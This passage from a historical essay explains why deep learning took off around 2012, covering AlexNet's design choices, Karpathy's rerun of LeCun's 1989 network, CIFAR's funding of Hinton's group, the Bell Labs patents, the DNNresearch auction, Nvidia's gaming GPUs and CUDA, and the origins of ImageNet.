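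Dropout's effect is harder to judge. The network overfitted substantially without it, but the paper does not report how much this raised the error rate. Dropout also roughly doubled the number of training steps. Randomly cropping and mirroring the images reduced overfitting too, and without this the team would have had to use a much smaller network. Varying training images in this way was an old technique that Simard and colleagues had used in 2003.

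Removing any one of AlexNet's five convolutional layers made the results worse, although each contained no more than 1% of the weights. This supports Hinton's old argument for depth, which he had made against support vector machines. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton name two main reasons for the victory, neither of which was a new learning method: the labelled images that Li's team had collected and Krizhevsky's very efficient use of multiple GPUs.

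### The 1989 network, rerun in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a deep-learning researcher, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network. The original digits appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the old size and used the same number as the original, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. To improve the network, Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, and separately tried a larger training set.

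| Version | Training images | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design | 7,291 | 82 |
| + modern measure of error | 7,291 | 87 |
| + modern rule for adjusting weights (AdamW) | 7,291 | 72 |
| + shifting images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| + dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 design with more data only | 50,000 | 54 |
| All modern methods and more data | 50,000 | 24 |

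Modern methods alone cut the errors by about 60%, and seven times more data alone cut them by about a third. Most of the gain from modern methods did not come from the inventions of 2006 to 2012, so this comparison is weaker evidence for new ideas over data and computing power than it seems. The largest single step, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the images. This needed no new theory, but it did need more computing power, because Karpathy had to raise the number of passes through the data from 23 to 60. AdamW appeared several years after AlexNet, so it cannot explain the 2012 revival. Dropout and rectified units together accounted for 11 of the 50 errors removed, though their share might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

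Rectified units made no substantial difference on their own. This is consistent with the vanishing-signal problem, because a signal has little distance over which to fade in a network of only four layers. The test therefore probably understates how much the new methods help a deep network. After adding these methods, Karpathy found few further gains in such a small network, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually be stuck without a bigger computer. The modern version would already have lengthened the original training run from three days to almost twelve.

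### How much was in stock?

In his 2012 lecture, Hinton blamed slow computers, small datasets and badly chosen starting weights. A longer list of his, reproduced in slides from the University of Waterloo, adds the wrong non-linearity (the function that each unit applies to its summed input). In that list, computers were "millions" of times too slow and labelled datasets "thousands" of times too small, compared with thousands and hundreds in the lecture.

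The 1989 network provides a check on Hinton's numbers. Its training took about 6 × 10^10 operations, counted the way OpenAI counted AlexNet's. AlexNet's training took roughly seven million times as many. ImageNet's contest set had about 165 times as many training images as the 1989 network used, although each was also far larger. Measured from 1989, Hinton's "millions" is right for computing power, but "hundreds" is closer for data. The two mistakes of method on his list were much easier to fix. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, had given up on neural networks in the 1980s for lack of computing power. In a passage quoted in Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, he likewise calls computing power probably the biggest difference, and the new squashing function and dropout "small things".

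The central ideas therefore existed by 1989, and the missing pieces were mostly small. Researchers lacked evidence about which ideas would work at scale. Rectified units were published decades before anyone discovered that they made deep networks easy to train. Many researchers took the failure of deep networks in the 1990s as proof that the method was flawed, when they could not yet train the networks long enough to test it.

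Some of the new methods of 2006 to 2012 were partly a product of better hardware, because finding the right starting weights, units and network size took many experiments that needed fast chips. This complicates the toy model, which treats methods and chips as separate inputs. Dropout was only months old when AlexNet won, so strictly speaking, the full set of methods had not been sitting unused. But Cireşan's group had set records in 2010 and 2011 without dropout, rectified units or pretraining. A somewhat weaker AlexNet was probably possible as soon as a team had ImageNet, a couple of GPUs and the skill to program them.

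## How did neural-network expertise survive, and who left?

By the mid-2000s, only a handful of groups were still working seriously on training large neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton led one in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio one in Montreal and Yann LeCun one at New York University. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Cireşan's team worked at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. A few more specialists worked in industry, including Simard's team at Microsoft.

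The three North American groups had close ties to one another, while the Lugano group was more separate. LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, in 1988, according to Understanding AI. He later worked with Bengio on handwriting recognition, according to an old page on LeCun's website.

### The Canadian programme

Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon University to Toronto in 1987. Toronto Life reports that he disliked the Department of Defense's role in funding most American AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by governments, offered him academic freedom and a decent salary. Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council also supported his work, according to CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024).

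Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a CIFAR fellowship from 1987 to 1998 and another from 2004 to 2014. In 1998 he went to University College London to found a computational neuroscience unit, and he returned to Toronto in October 2001. Between the fellowships, during some of the worst years for neural networks, he depended on ordinary academic posts.

In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a new CIFAR programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About fifteen people, including biologists and engineers, made the case for it at a hotel in Vancouver. CIFAR gave them roughly $10 million over ten years, or about $67,000 a year for each of the fifteen, enough for a graduate student or two and some travel. Their universities already paid their salaries, so a small sum could keep a scattered group working together. Hinton led the programme for its first ten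 years, and CIFAR renewed it in 2008 and 2014, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*.

Sandusky's list of early members includes LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling, Richard Zemel and Nando de Freitas, but nobody from Lugano. In 2005 the programme started a week-long summer school with 28 participants. According to the timetable in CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), Hinton taught an efficient way to train deep networks at the 2007 school, and Bengio lectured on deep architectures. Other lecturers covered biological vision and optical illusions. The organisers put the slides online so that people who had not won a place could also learn from them.

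Much of this money came from taxpayers, on terms that did not depend on which methods were popular. The federal contribution to CIFAR was meant to strengthen the "preparation, attraction and retention of highly qualified personnel", according to the 2007–08 entry in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database. A funder with that aim can support a good researcher whose subject has gone out of fashion. CIFAR was one of several backers of neural networks, though some retellings make it almost the only one in the world. Lugano had Swiss and European funding, Microsoft paid Simard's team, and Google gave Hinton's group $600,000 before it bought his company, according to Global Venturing's *Google acquires neural net University of Toronto spin-out DNNresearch*.

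### Bell Labs and the patents

At Bell Labs, LeCun's group turned convolutional networks into a commercial cheque reader. AT&T had bought NCR, which made machines that sorted and photographed cheques for banks, but people still had to type in the amounts. LeCun told the story in a Twitter thread, which flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs* copied in full. A French bank, Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne, first put the system into its cash machines, and commercial use in banks began a year later, in 1995. The system read about half of the cheques and passed the rest to human operators. At one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as quoted by Understanding AI.

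In 1996 AT&T broke itself up. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers went to a new company called Lucent, and the product team went to NCR. AT&T's lawyers gave NCR the two patents on convolutional networks because NCR sold the products that used them. LeCun says that nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was, and that he was now "essentially forbidden" to work on his own invention. He stopped working on machine learning and started DjVu, a format for compressing scanned pages, with his colleague Léon Bottou.

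By his own account, LeCun returned to convolutional networks after leaving AT&T in early 2002, while the patents were still in force, hoping that NCR would not realise it owned them. NCR never did, and LeCun writes that he opened champagne when they expired in 2007.

That date looks too early. AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing* describes one of the patents, which AT&T filed on 30 November 1989 and the patent office issued on 19 November 1991. An American patent of that age lasts 17 years from issue or 20 years from filing, whichever is longer. This one could have run until November 2009, and the other, which LeCun says AT&T filed in 1990, until 2010. (AI Archaeology's estimate of 2011 mistakenly counts the 20 years from issue.) LeCun's date can be right only if the owner stopped paying the renewal fees.

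LeCun gives other reasons for the switch to image compression on a version of his website from about 2004. He thought his work on handwriting had "reached a point of diminishing return", particularly because AT&T had spun off NCR, the main outlet for that work. He also expected digital libraries to become one of the Web's most important uses. The page does not mention patents, but in 2004 he had good reason to keep quiet about them, since he was publishing work on face detection with convolutional networks while NCR still owned the rights. The patents were probably a real obstacle, though one of several. Even in the Twitter thread, he adds that neural networks "were becoming unpopular anyways".

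A similar correction applies to a Financial Times interview with LeCun from January 2026, in which the journalist Melissa Heikkilä describes neural networks as "practically a dead field" in his student days. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes the interview, which places Hinton at Carnegie Mellon at the time. That agrees with Hinton's own dates of 1982 to 1987, but "dead" fits only the start of that period. On his website, LeCun recalls a surge of interest in the mid-1980s, and a commenter on Language Log points out that Bell Labs was willing to hire him to work on neural networks.

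Because of the break-up, the field lost about six years of LeCun's work on convolutional networks, which he knew better than anyone. This probably delayed the breakthrough by much less than six years, since the computers of the late 1990s were too slow and nobody had a suitable collection of photographs. The patents did not stop other people from using convolutional networks. Simard, who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, set his 2003 record with one while the patents were still in force. The more lasting loss was probably the students LeCun would have trained in those years.

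### Statistics and a hedge fund

Many people left neural networks but stayed in machine learning. Christopher Burges, for example, worked on handwriting recognition with LeCun and Bengio in 1995 and published a widely read tutorial on support vector machines in 1998.

Hinton moved some way towards statistics. His CV lists eight journal papers from 1998 to 2000, none with "neural network" in the title. Several are about mixture models, which describe complicated data as a blend of simple distributions. The University of Toronto's Neural Network Research Group listed Bayesian inference among its projects on an old web page, and its faculty included the statisticians Radford Neal and Rob Tibshirani. This work was useful later. In a 2002 paper, Hinton introduced contrastive divergence, a shortcut for training certain statistical models, and in 2006 his group used it for pretraining.

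Peter Brown and Robert Mercer left research altogether, as Brown recounts in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). Brown was Hinton's first graduate student, at Carnegie Mellon, and then worked with Mercer at IBM on speech recognition, translation and models that predict the next word. One of these models learned from about 100 million words, which Brown compares with 300 billion for ChatGPT.

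Reviewers disliked the approach. One dismissed their first translation paper in two sentences, saying that everyone had rejected the idea by 1950, but the conference accepted it. The American military's research agency had given them a translation contract. Brown was happy at IBM and threw away the first letters from Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund. Mercer, who could not afford to send a second daughter to Stanford on his IBM salary, went to look at the fund. In 1993, just after Brown's daughter was born, the fund's founder, Jim Simons, offered to double Brown's pay. Brown says he left "purely for financial reasons".

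Brown and Mercer's departure from IBM shows how little it took to lose experienced people. IBM could have matched the offer they left for at the price of one more salary, if it had known what their work would be worth thirty years later. They are an awkward example of talent lost to the neural-network winter, though, because they left before it began and their IBM models were not neural networks.

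### What people know that papers leave out

Training a network involves many small decisions, and a bad one can make a sound method look hopeless. In the late 1980s Alex Waibel's team trained networks to tell the Japanese sounds /b/, /d/ and /g/ apart, which took weeks on a supercomputer. Bottou recalls getting a word recogniser based on similar networks to run on an ordinary workstation by using a more efficient design and stochastic gradient descent. This method adjusts the weights after every example or small batch instead of after a full pass through the data, so 10,000 examples can mean 10,000 adjustments per pass instead of one. According to LeCun's website, most of the sophisticated methods in the mathematical literature were "practically useless" for neural networks because they needed a full pass for each adjustment.

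Another difficulty was the size of each adjustment, which LeCun calls a "major headache". Suppose a weight is a distance w from its best value and the error is ½cw², where c measures how sharply the error curves. The slope is cw, so a step of s times the slope changes the distance from w to (1 − sc)w.

With s = 0.01, a weight with c = 100 reaches its best value in one step, but a weight with c = 1 covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 460 steps to cover 99% of the original distance. Tripling s to 0.03 would speed up the second weight, but the first weight's distance from its best value would double at every step, on alternating sides, and the error would keep growing. In 1993 LeCun, Simard and Barak Pearlmutter published a way of estimating the sharpest curvature, which shows how large a step is safe. A newcomer who had neither read that paper nor learned the method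 from someone who had could easily have blamed the network.

Software preserved some of this knowledge. LeCun and Bottou wrote a program called SN for neural-network experiments and used versions of it for years, and the Toronto group had its own, called Xerion. Papers preserved more. LeCun recalls in his thread that after the break-up he and his colleagues wrote up what they had done in the early 1990s. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reviewed the main ways of recognising handwritten characters and compared them on a standard set of digits. AlexNet's design is close enough to the networks of that period that a competent outsider could have reconstructed much of it from print. It was harder to learn from print whether a failing network had a bug, the wrong step size or too little data, and students picked that up by working next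 to someone who had seen all three.

### The auction of DNNresearch

AlexNet made this experience valuable. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on Metz's book, reports that the Chinese search company Baidu was the first to try to recruit Hinton. He, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no product and no other staff. Hinton later said they did this because companies spend about ten times as much on acquisitions as on salaries, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, which summarises the talk he gave.

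They held an auction in December 2012 during the NIPS conference at a Lake Tahoe casino. Each bid had to be at least $1 million higher than the last. Microsoft, Baidu, Google and DeepMind, then a London start-up, took part. Google won, and *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported the purchase the following March but gave no price. Later accounts put the price at $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person.

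Google already knew Hinton, who had spent time there as a "64-year-old intern" (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). Other companies were slower to see the value of his work. Through an intern, Hinton offered better speech recognition for free to Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, but the company turned it down.

In December 2013 Facebook announced that LeCun would head its new research centre (Braun, 2014), and in 2014 Baidu hired Ng. Three large companies had thus picked research leaders from the early members of one small Canadian programme. Bengio stayed in Montreal, and Hinton kept his university post while working half-time for Google. Many others left Canada. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* quotes a recollection of an "exodus" as American companies hired away students and professors. Hinton's slides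 from about 2017, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, cite a newspaper report that people with new doctorates in deep learning were earning $300,000 to $500,000 in industry.

### How much did the shortage of people slow things down?

Such prices show that experts were scarce, but not how much the scarcity delayed the revival. If the summer school had taken 28 people every year from 2005 to 2012, about 220 would have attended, though some came mainly for the vision science. Including graduates of Lugano and a few other places, perhaps 300 people had learned to train deep networks from someone with long experience. If each expert trained one more per year, their number would double annually and reach 10,000 in about five years.

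The first big applications came sooner. LeCun recalls in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that virtually every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning helped. There were few such systems, and a small team at each company could serve millions of users. Researchers who had spent years on support vector machines already knew most of the mathematics, so they could learn the new methods much faster than beginners.

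After 2012, the shortage of experts probably limited the number of problems people could work on at once more than it slowed progress on the most profitable ones. A company or scientific field without its own expert might have lost a year or two. Before 2012, the shortage could hardly have delayed progress by more than about three years, because ImageNet appeared only in 2009. Both figures are rough judgements. High pay also helped end the shortage by attracting newcomers. Sandusky counts more than 2,700 alumni of the summer school over twenty years, or about 135 a year, nearly five times the size of the first class.

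### Design or luck?

CIFAR presents the survival of neural networks as a reward for patience, and much supports this view. It hired Hinton in 1987, backed him again in 2004, when most computer scientists thought he was wrong, and deliberately paid for teaching. But the main aim of the 2004 proposal was to find out how the brain learns to see. Mel Silverman, the official who recommended it, was a physician who noticed that the others in the room went quiet when Hinton spoke. He was betting on people, and could not have known that graphics chips and millions of labelled photographs would prove them right. A fair test of the policy would also have to count the equally adventurous programmes that failed.

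Luck played a large part in who stayed. NCR did not notice what it owned, and LeCun returned to neural networks after six years on another subject. Brown might have stayed at IBM if his daughter had been born a few years later.

At least some expertise was more likely to survive than any one group was. If each of the four academic groups had an even chance of giving up before 2012, and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one would last was 94%. But the groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York shared a programme and depended on some of the same people. If those three would either all have lasted or all have given up, the chance falls to 75%, and without the fourth group, in Lugano, it would have been 50%.

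## Why were suitable chips on sale before AI needed them?

CIFAR's programme gave Hinton and his colleagues about $1 million a year. Nvidia spent $1,003 million on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2012, according to its *Form 10-K* (2012), an annual report to American regulators. It had 5,042 people doing this work and estimated that its most advanced GPUs took thousands of man-years to create. People who played video games could pay for development on this scale, which no group of neural-network researchers could have afforded.

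### From triangles to small programs

A three-dimensional game describes its world as a mesh of triangles. For every frame, the computer must work out where each corner falls on the screen, which pixels each triangle covers and what colour each pixel should be. Moving one corner means multiplying its coordinates by a 4-by-4 grid of numbers, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. Colouring the pixels takes far more work. At 60 frames a second, a screen of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels requires 115 million pixels to be coloured every second, or 11.5 billion operations if each pixel takes 100. A graphics chip can colour many pixels at once because the colour of one hardly depends on the colours of the others.

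The graphics chips of the 1990s did this with fixed circuits. A programmer could choose a texture or switch on fog, but could not make the chip calculate anything its designers had not foreseen. From about 2001, starting with Nvidia's GeForce 3, game programmers could make water ripple or metal shine by writing shaders, short programs that the chip runs once for every corner or every pixel. In Nvidia's *2011 Annual Review*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes the programmable chip as a palette for software developers' "artistic vision". In 2002 Nvidia's main rival, ATI, brought out the Radeon 9700, whose pixel shaders could handle floating-point numbers, which were much more precise than the numbers earlier pixel shaders had used.

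### Matrices disguised as pictures

Researchers soon noticed that a chip that could run any short program on millions of pixels could also do other arithmetic, if they presented it as drawing. To multiply two matrices, a researcher stored each one as a texture, the kind of image that a game wraps around a wall or a face, with numbers in place of colours. The researcher then had the chip draw a flat rectangle with one pixel for each entry in the product. For each pixel, the shader multiplied a row of the first texture by a column of the second, pair by pair, and added up the results. For a row of (1, 2) and a column of (3, 4), it calculated 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 and stored 11 in the pixel.

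Early shaders could hold only a few instructions, so a long matrix row needed several passes, each adding to the picture from the pass before. Because the results were stored as a picture, bugs showed up as wrong colours. Larsen and McAllister of the University of North Carolina multiplied matrices this way in 2001, using numbers with only 256 possible values.

The results were often disappointing. In 2004 Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan of Stanford University found that even a nearly optimal program for multiplying matrices on a GPU was markedly less efficient than a good one on a CPU. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices uses every number 1,000 times. A CPU keeps the numbers it is using in a small, fast memory, but the graphics chips of the time could not fetch stored numbers quickly enough to keep their processors busy.

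### CUDA

Nvidia introduced CUDA on 15 November 2006 with its GeForce 8 series of cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CUDA is Already 5 Years Old*. CUDA let programmers write in a version of C, an ordinary programming language, without having to deal with textures and rectangles.

The new chips also gave each group of processors a small, fast memory to share. In a matrix multiplication, a group can load a block of 16 by 16 numbers from each matrix and use every number 16 times before fetching the next block. This cuts traffic to the card's main memory by a factor of 16, which eased the bottleneck the Stanford group had found. Nvidia built CUDA into all its later GPUs, including those for customers who only played games.

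A card's peak speed is its number of processors times its clock speed times two, because each processor can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. The GTX 580 had 512 processors running at 1.544 billion ticks a second, so its peak speed was 1.58 trillion operations a second, or 1.58 teraflop/s. The speeds of the first two cards are rougher estimates because their chips did not have uniform processors. The prices in the table are launch prices.

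| Card | Year | Launch price | Peak speed (billion operations a second) | Dollars per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATI Radeon 9700 Pro | 2002 | $399 | about 20 | about 20 |
| GeForce 7800 GTX | 2005 | $599 | about 165 | 3.63 |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | $599 | 346 | 1.73 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | 2008 | $649 | 622 | 1.04 |
| GeForce GTX 580 | 2010 | $499 | 1,581 | 0.32 |

Graphics card speed rose about 80-fold in eight years, while the price of a top card stayed within a few hundred dollars. But from the first CUDA card to the GTX 580, speed doubled only about every 22 months, about as fast as in computing generally. A researcher who switched from CPUs to GPUs in those years therefore got one large gain in speed, followed by growth at the usual rate.

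AlexNet's two GTX 580s cost somewhat more than the table shows, because the team used a version with twice the usual memory, but the pair would still have cost little more than $1,000. The network would not have fitted on two 8800 GTXs, which each had only a quarter of the memory. Even with enough memory, they would have needed about 25 days for the same calculations instead of five and a half.

### The first neural networks on graphics cards

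In *GPU Implementation of Neural Networks* (2004), Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used a Radeon 9700 Pro graphics card to run a network that finds text in images. They grouped many inputs so that the chip could process them in one large matrix multiplication, and reported a 20-fold speed-up. They did not train a network this way. A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained and ran a network on a GPU, a little over three times faster than on a Pentium 4.

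Convolutional networks needed an extra step, because sliding a small filter across a picture is not obviously a matrix multiplication. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) copied every patch of the picture into its own row of a matrix. A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 28 by 28 picture in 576 positions, so the matrix has 576 rows and 25 columns, and one multiplication applies all the filters at every position. The matrix takes about 18 times as much memory as the picture, but it makes the calculation regular enough for a GPU.

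Their GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than ordinary code on a CPU. But the same method with a well-tuned CPU library was 2.4 to 3.0 times faster, so the graphics card itself added only about a third more speed. Researchers had to write shaders to get that gain. Oh and Jung's much larger speedup is probably due partly to a slower CPU program.

By 2009 the advantage of graphics cards was much greater. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that they had trained deep networks up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core CPU. They kept the weights on the card and sent over training examples in large batches, because the link between the card and the rest of the computer was slow. A four-layer network with 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, took about a day to train instead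 of several weeks.

Cheap parallel chips were on sale from 2001, but they became clearly worth the effort of using for neural networks only between 2006 and 2009. The fortyfold speed-up that Cireşan's group measured in 2010 is consistent with this timing. Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network for speech recognition. Hinton then wrote to Nvidia, saying he had just told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy its cards and asking for a free one, but the company refused, according to Understanding AI.

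### How much did the switch to GPUs add?

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimates that ordinary hardware improved roughly 50,000-fold, by one measure, in the decades after the 1960s. The first move to GPUs made deep learning another 5 to 15 times faster, and by 2012 the speedup from GPUs had passed 35 times. Ordinary chips therefore contributed between 15 and 16 doublings over decades, and GPUs added about five within a few years.

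Thompson and colleagues also found that the largest neural networks grew about as fast as ordinary hardware improved, so the cost of running them stayed about the same. The only computing power that could have built up unused by 2009 was therefore the extra power of GPUs.

The range of 5 to 15 may be too low for neural networks. It matches what Raina's team reported for sparse coding, a different way of learning features from unlabelled data, but their figure for deep networks was up to 70.

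Comparing prices gives a rough check on how much the GPU contributed. The Australian cluster trained to read Japanese characters in 2000 cost 92 cents for each million operations a second. A $499 GTX 580 running at a third of its peak speed cost about a tenth of a cent, a nearly thousandfold drop. A doubling every two years would account for a factor of 32 over the decade, leaving a factor of about 30 for the GPU. This overstates the GPU's contribution, because the cluster's price included whole computers. Adding $1,500 for a computer to hold two cards reduces the GPU's factor to about 12.

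### Who paid for the chips?

Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2012 was $4.0 billion, and Nvidia divided it among three businesses.

| Business | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for desktop and notebook computers, mainly GeForce | $2.54 billion | 64% |
| Professional: Quadro for designers, Tesla for scientific computing | $864 million | 22% |
| Consumer: phone and tablet chips, game-console royalties, cars | $591 million | 15% |

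The first line included licence fees from the CPU maker Intel, so not all of it came from gamers. Intel had agreed in January 2011 to pay $1.5 billion over six years. Games were still the main reason to buy a powerful GeForce card, and Nvidia had sold more than a billion GeForce chips in twelve years.

CUDA-capable chips spread as fast as gamers bought graphics cards. Nvidia had shipped more than 70 million by May 2008 (De Maesschalck, 2008), more than 350 million by around November 2011, and more than 415 million a year later, according to a company press release (Nvidia, 2012). It was then shipping about 65 million a year, so its whole research budget came to roughly $15 per chip.

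### What investors thought of CUDA

Wall Street reacted to CUDA "with dismay", according to a New Yorker article quoted by Understanding AI. Nvidia was spending heavily ("many billions", says one commentator in the article) on a kind of computing with few customers, and by the end of 2008 its shares had fallen by 70%.

The company's accounts suggest a milder version. Nvidia spent $4.3 billion on research and development in financial years 2008 to 2012, according to its *Form 10-K* (2010) and the 2012 filing. That total also covered gaming features, phone chips and everything else, so CUDA can have accounted for only part of it, though the extra circuits added something to the cost of making every chip.

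The fall in the share price also had other causes. An investment of $100 in Nvidia in January 2007 was worth $119 a year later and $37 in January 2009. In that second year, an index of semiconductor companies also lost 40% during the financial crisis, and Nvidia had to set aside $188 million because weak packaging material was making some of its notebook chips fail. Investors still saw little reward for CUDA by January 2012, when the $100 was worth $71 and the same sum in the index was worth $122.

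It is hard to tell how many people were using CUDA. According to the New Yorker article, downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. In May 2012 Huang announced that total downloads had risen from 150,000 to more than 1.5 million. SlashGear's *NVIDIA's Jen-Hsung Huang Shows Explosive Growth Of CUDA At GTC 2012* (2012) dates the starting figure to 2008, and insideHPC's *Hybrid Computing's Radical Growth* (2012) dates it to 2007. Both accounts could be true, since a running total can grow while yearly downloads shrink. However, Tom's Hardware had put the total at just over a million six months earlier, and half a million downloads in six months does not look like a decline.

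### Oil, molecules and bonds

Nvidia found the scientific customers Huang had hoped for. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and reconstruct the layers of rock from the echoes, which takes a great deal of repetitive arithmetic. De Maesschalck reported that one oil company expected a prototype cluster of 128 GPU nodes to outperform its existing 4,000 CPUs. Chevron and General Electric's health-care business were customers by 2010, and AMBER, a program that simulates the movements of molecules, ran up to 50 times faster on a GPU. In a sales presentation, Nvidia (2009) said Bloomberg, the financial information company, could price bonds with 48 GPUs costing $144,000 instead of 2,000 CPUs costing $4 million. These are the seller's own figures and probably show the best cases.

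Interest among specialists grew fast. Nvidia told investors that the number of booths featuring CUDA at the main supercomputing conference rose from one in 2007 to 33 in 2008 and 75 in 2009, about a quarter of the total. China's Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest computer in late 2010, had about 7,100 Nvidia GPUs, over 3,500 times as many as AlexNet would use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee was planning a machine called Titan with 18,000.

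These customers helped turn CUDA into a dependable tool with good software for matrix arithmetic, which neural networks also needed. But they could not have supported the chips on their own. Nvidia sold enough GPUs to equip Titan about every two and a half hours, and its Tesla sales fell in the year to January 2012.

Scientists also had a reason to buy the expensive Tesla cards, because many simulations need double-precision numbers, with about 16 significant digits, and the GTX 580 processed these at only an eighth of its normal speed. Neural networks, like games, don't need that precision, so a gaming card suited Krizhevsky well.

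In April 2012, six months before AlexNet's victory, Huang's letter in Nvidia's *2012 Annual Review* discussed gamers, designers, molecular dynamics, seismic data and the risks of share portfolios, but not machine learning. He expected cloud data centres to be the next big customers, but wrote that GPUs would help them "deliver rich graphics". Nvidia's revenue reached a record $4.28 billion in the following financial year, which included the ImageNet contest. GPU sales grew by only 2%, while sales of chips for phones and tablets grew by half, according to Nvidia's *2013 Annual Review*.

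### Two cards in 415 million

AlexNet was trained on two of the roughly 416 million CUDA-capable GPUs that Nvidia had sold, or one in every 208 million. Those two cards made up a larger share of the total computing power, because most of the others were slower and many were in laptops. If the average chip was a tenth as fast as AlexNet's GTX 580s, their share was about one part in 21 million. Either way, neural-network researchers were far too small a market to influence what Nvidia made.

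Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a hundred million. Suppose a new design costs $400 million. Spread over a year's sales of 65 million chips, that adds about $6 to each. It would add about $22,000 to each if the company sold only Titan's 18,000 GPUs, and $200,000 if its only customers were a thousand machine-learning researchers who bought two cards each. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard warned in 2005 that special hardware for machine learning usually ended in disaster because it was expensive, soon out of date and short of good software. They recommended GPUs because ordinary computers already had them.

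Graphics hardware kept the advantage that Moravec had thought might be fleeting, because gamers bought faster cards every few years and those sales paid for new designs.

Until 2012 the supply of suitable chips did not depend on interest in AI, though AI's place among Nvidia's customers has since changed completely. Nvidia advertised CUDA for physics, finance and oil, and gamers would have bought almost exactly as many cards if nobody had been working on neural networks. CUDA did have one link to neural-network research. Ian Buck, who led its development at Nvidia, had written a language for general-purpose computing on GPUs as a student at Stanford, and he knew from his work as second author of the 2005 paper that the chips could train networks.

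## Where did the large datasets come from?

Photographs, text and recordings accumulated for reasons that had little to do with AI. The neural networks of 2012 learned from examples paired with correct answers. Some of the text already came with usable answers, but most of the photographs on the web had to be labelled before they could be used for training, unlike gamers' graphics cards, which could train a network without modification.

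### What piled up by itself

Google's image search covered 250 million pictures when it opened in 2001, 1 billion in 2005 and 10 billion in July 2010, according to Weintraub's *Google event* (2010). A Google press release (2004) gives 880 million for February 2004, which is consistent with this growth. The total rose fortyfold in nine years, doubling about every 20 months, which is close to the rate at which computing power grew. Flickr had a million photographs in October 2004 and announced its three-billionth four years later in Champ's *3 Billion!* (2008). Facebook had counted 10 billion uploads by October 2008, according to The Next Web's *Flickr hits 6 billion total photos* (2011), but outsiders could not use most of them.

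Text and speech data also accumulated. In 2006 Google released counts of short word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages. A year later it opened GOOG-411, a free telephone directory service whose callers also supplied speech for training recognisers. By 2012 its researchers had 5,870 hours of voice searches and dictation for training networks. Only Google could use those recordings, unlike the public photographs on Flickr, which anyone could download.

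The words around a picture on a web page give some clue to what it shows. In 2008 Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman used such clues to build Tiny Images. They sent nouns to search engines and kept 80 million of the results, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, without checking them by hand. Deng, Dong and colleagues estimated in *ImageNet* (2009) that only 10 to 25% of the images in an average Tiny Images category were clean.

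### Earlier image sets

Carefully labelled collections were tiny by comparison. Fei-Fei Li had checked the pictures for one of them, Caltech-101, over a few months as a graduate student at Caltech. Another, PASCAL VOC, was part of a yearly European contest that began in 2005. Most object recognition research relied on these two and Caltech-256, the successor to Caltech-101, according to the abstract of Li's 2010 talk at the CMU Robotics Institute.

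The table draws on *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) and the 2009 paper. The last column is calculated by division.

| Image set | Categories | Labelled images | Images per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (2004) | 101 | about 9,000 | about 90 |
| PASCAL VOC (2010 edition) | 20 | 19,737 | about 990 |
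| ImageNet as first published (2009) | 5,247 | 3.2 million | about 610 |
| ImageNet contest, training images (2012) | 1,000 | 1.28 million | about 1,280 |
| Full ImageNet (2014) | 21,841 | 14.2 million | about 650 |

People use the name ImageNet for both the full collection and the contest set, which can cause confusion, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The winning entry, AlexNet, used the contest set.

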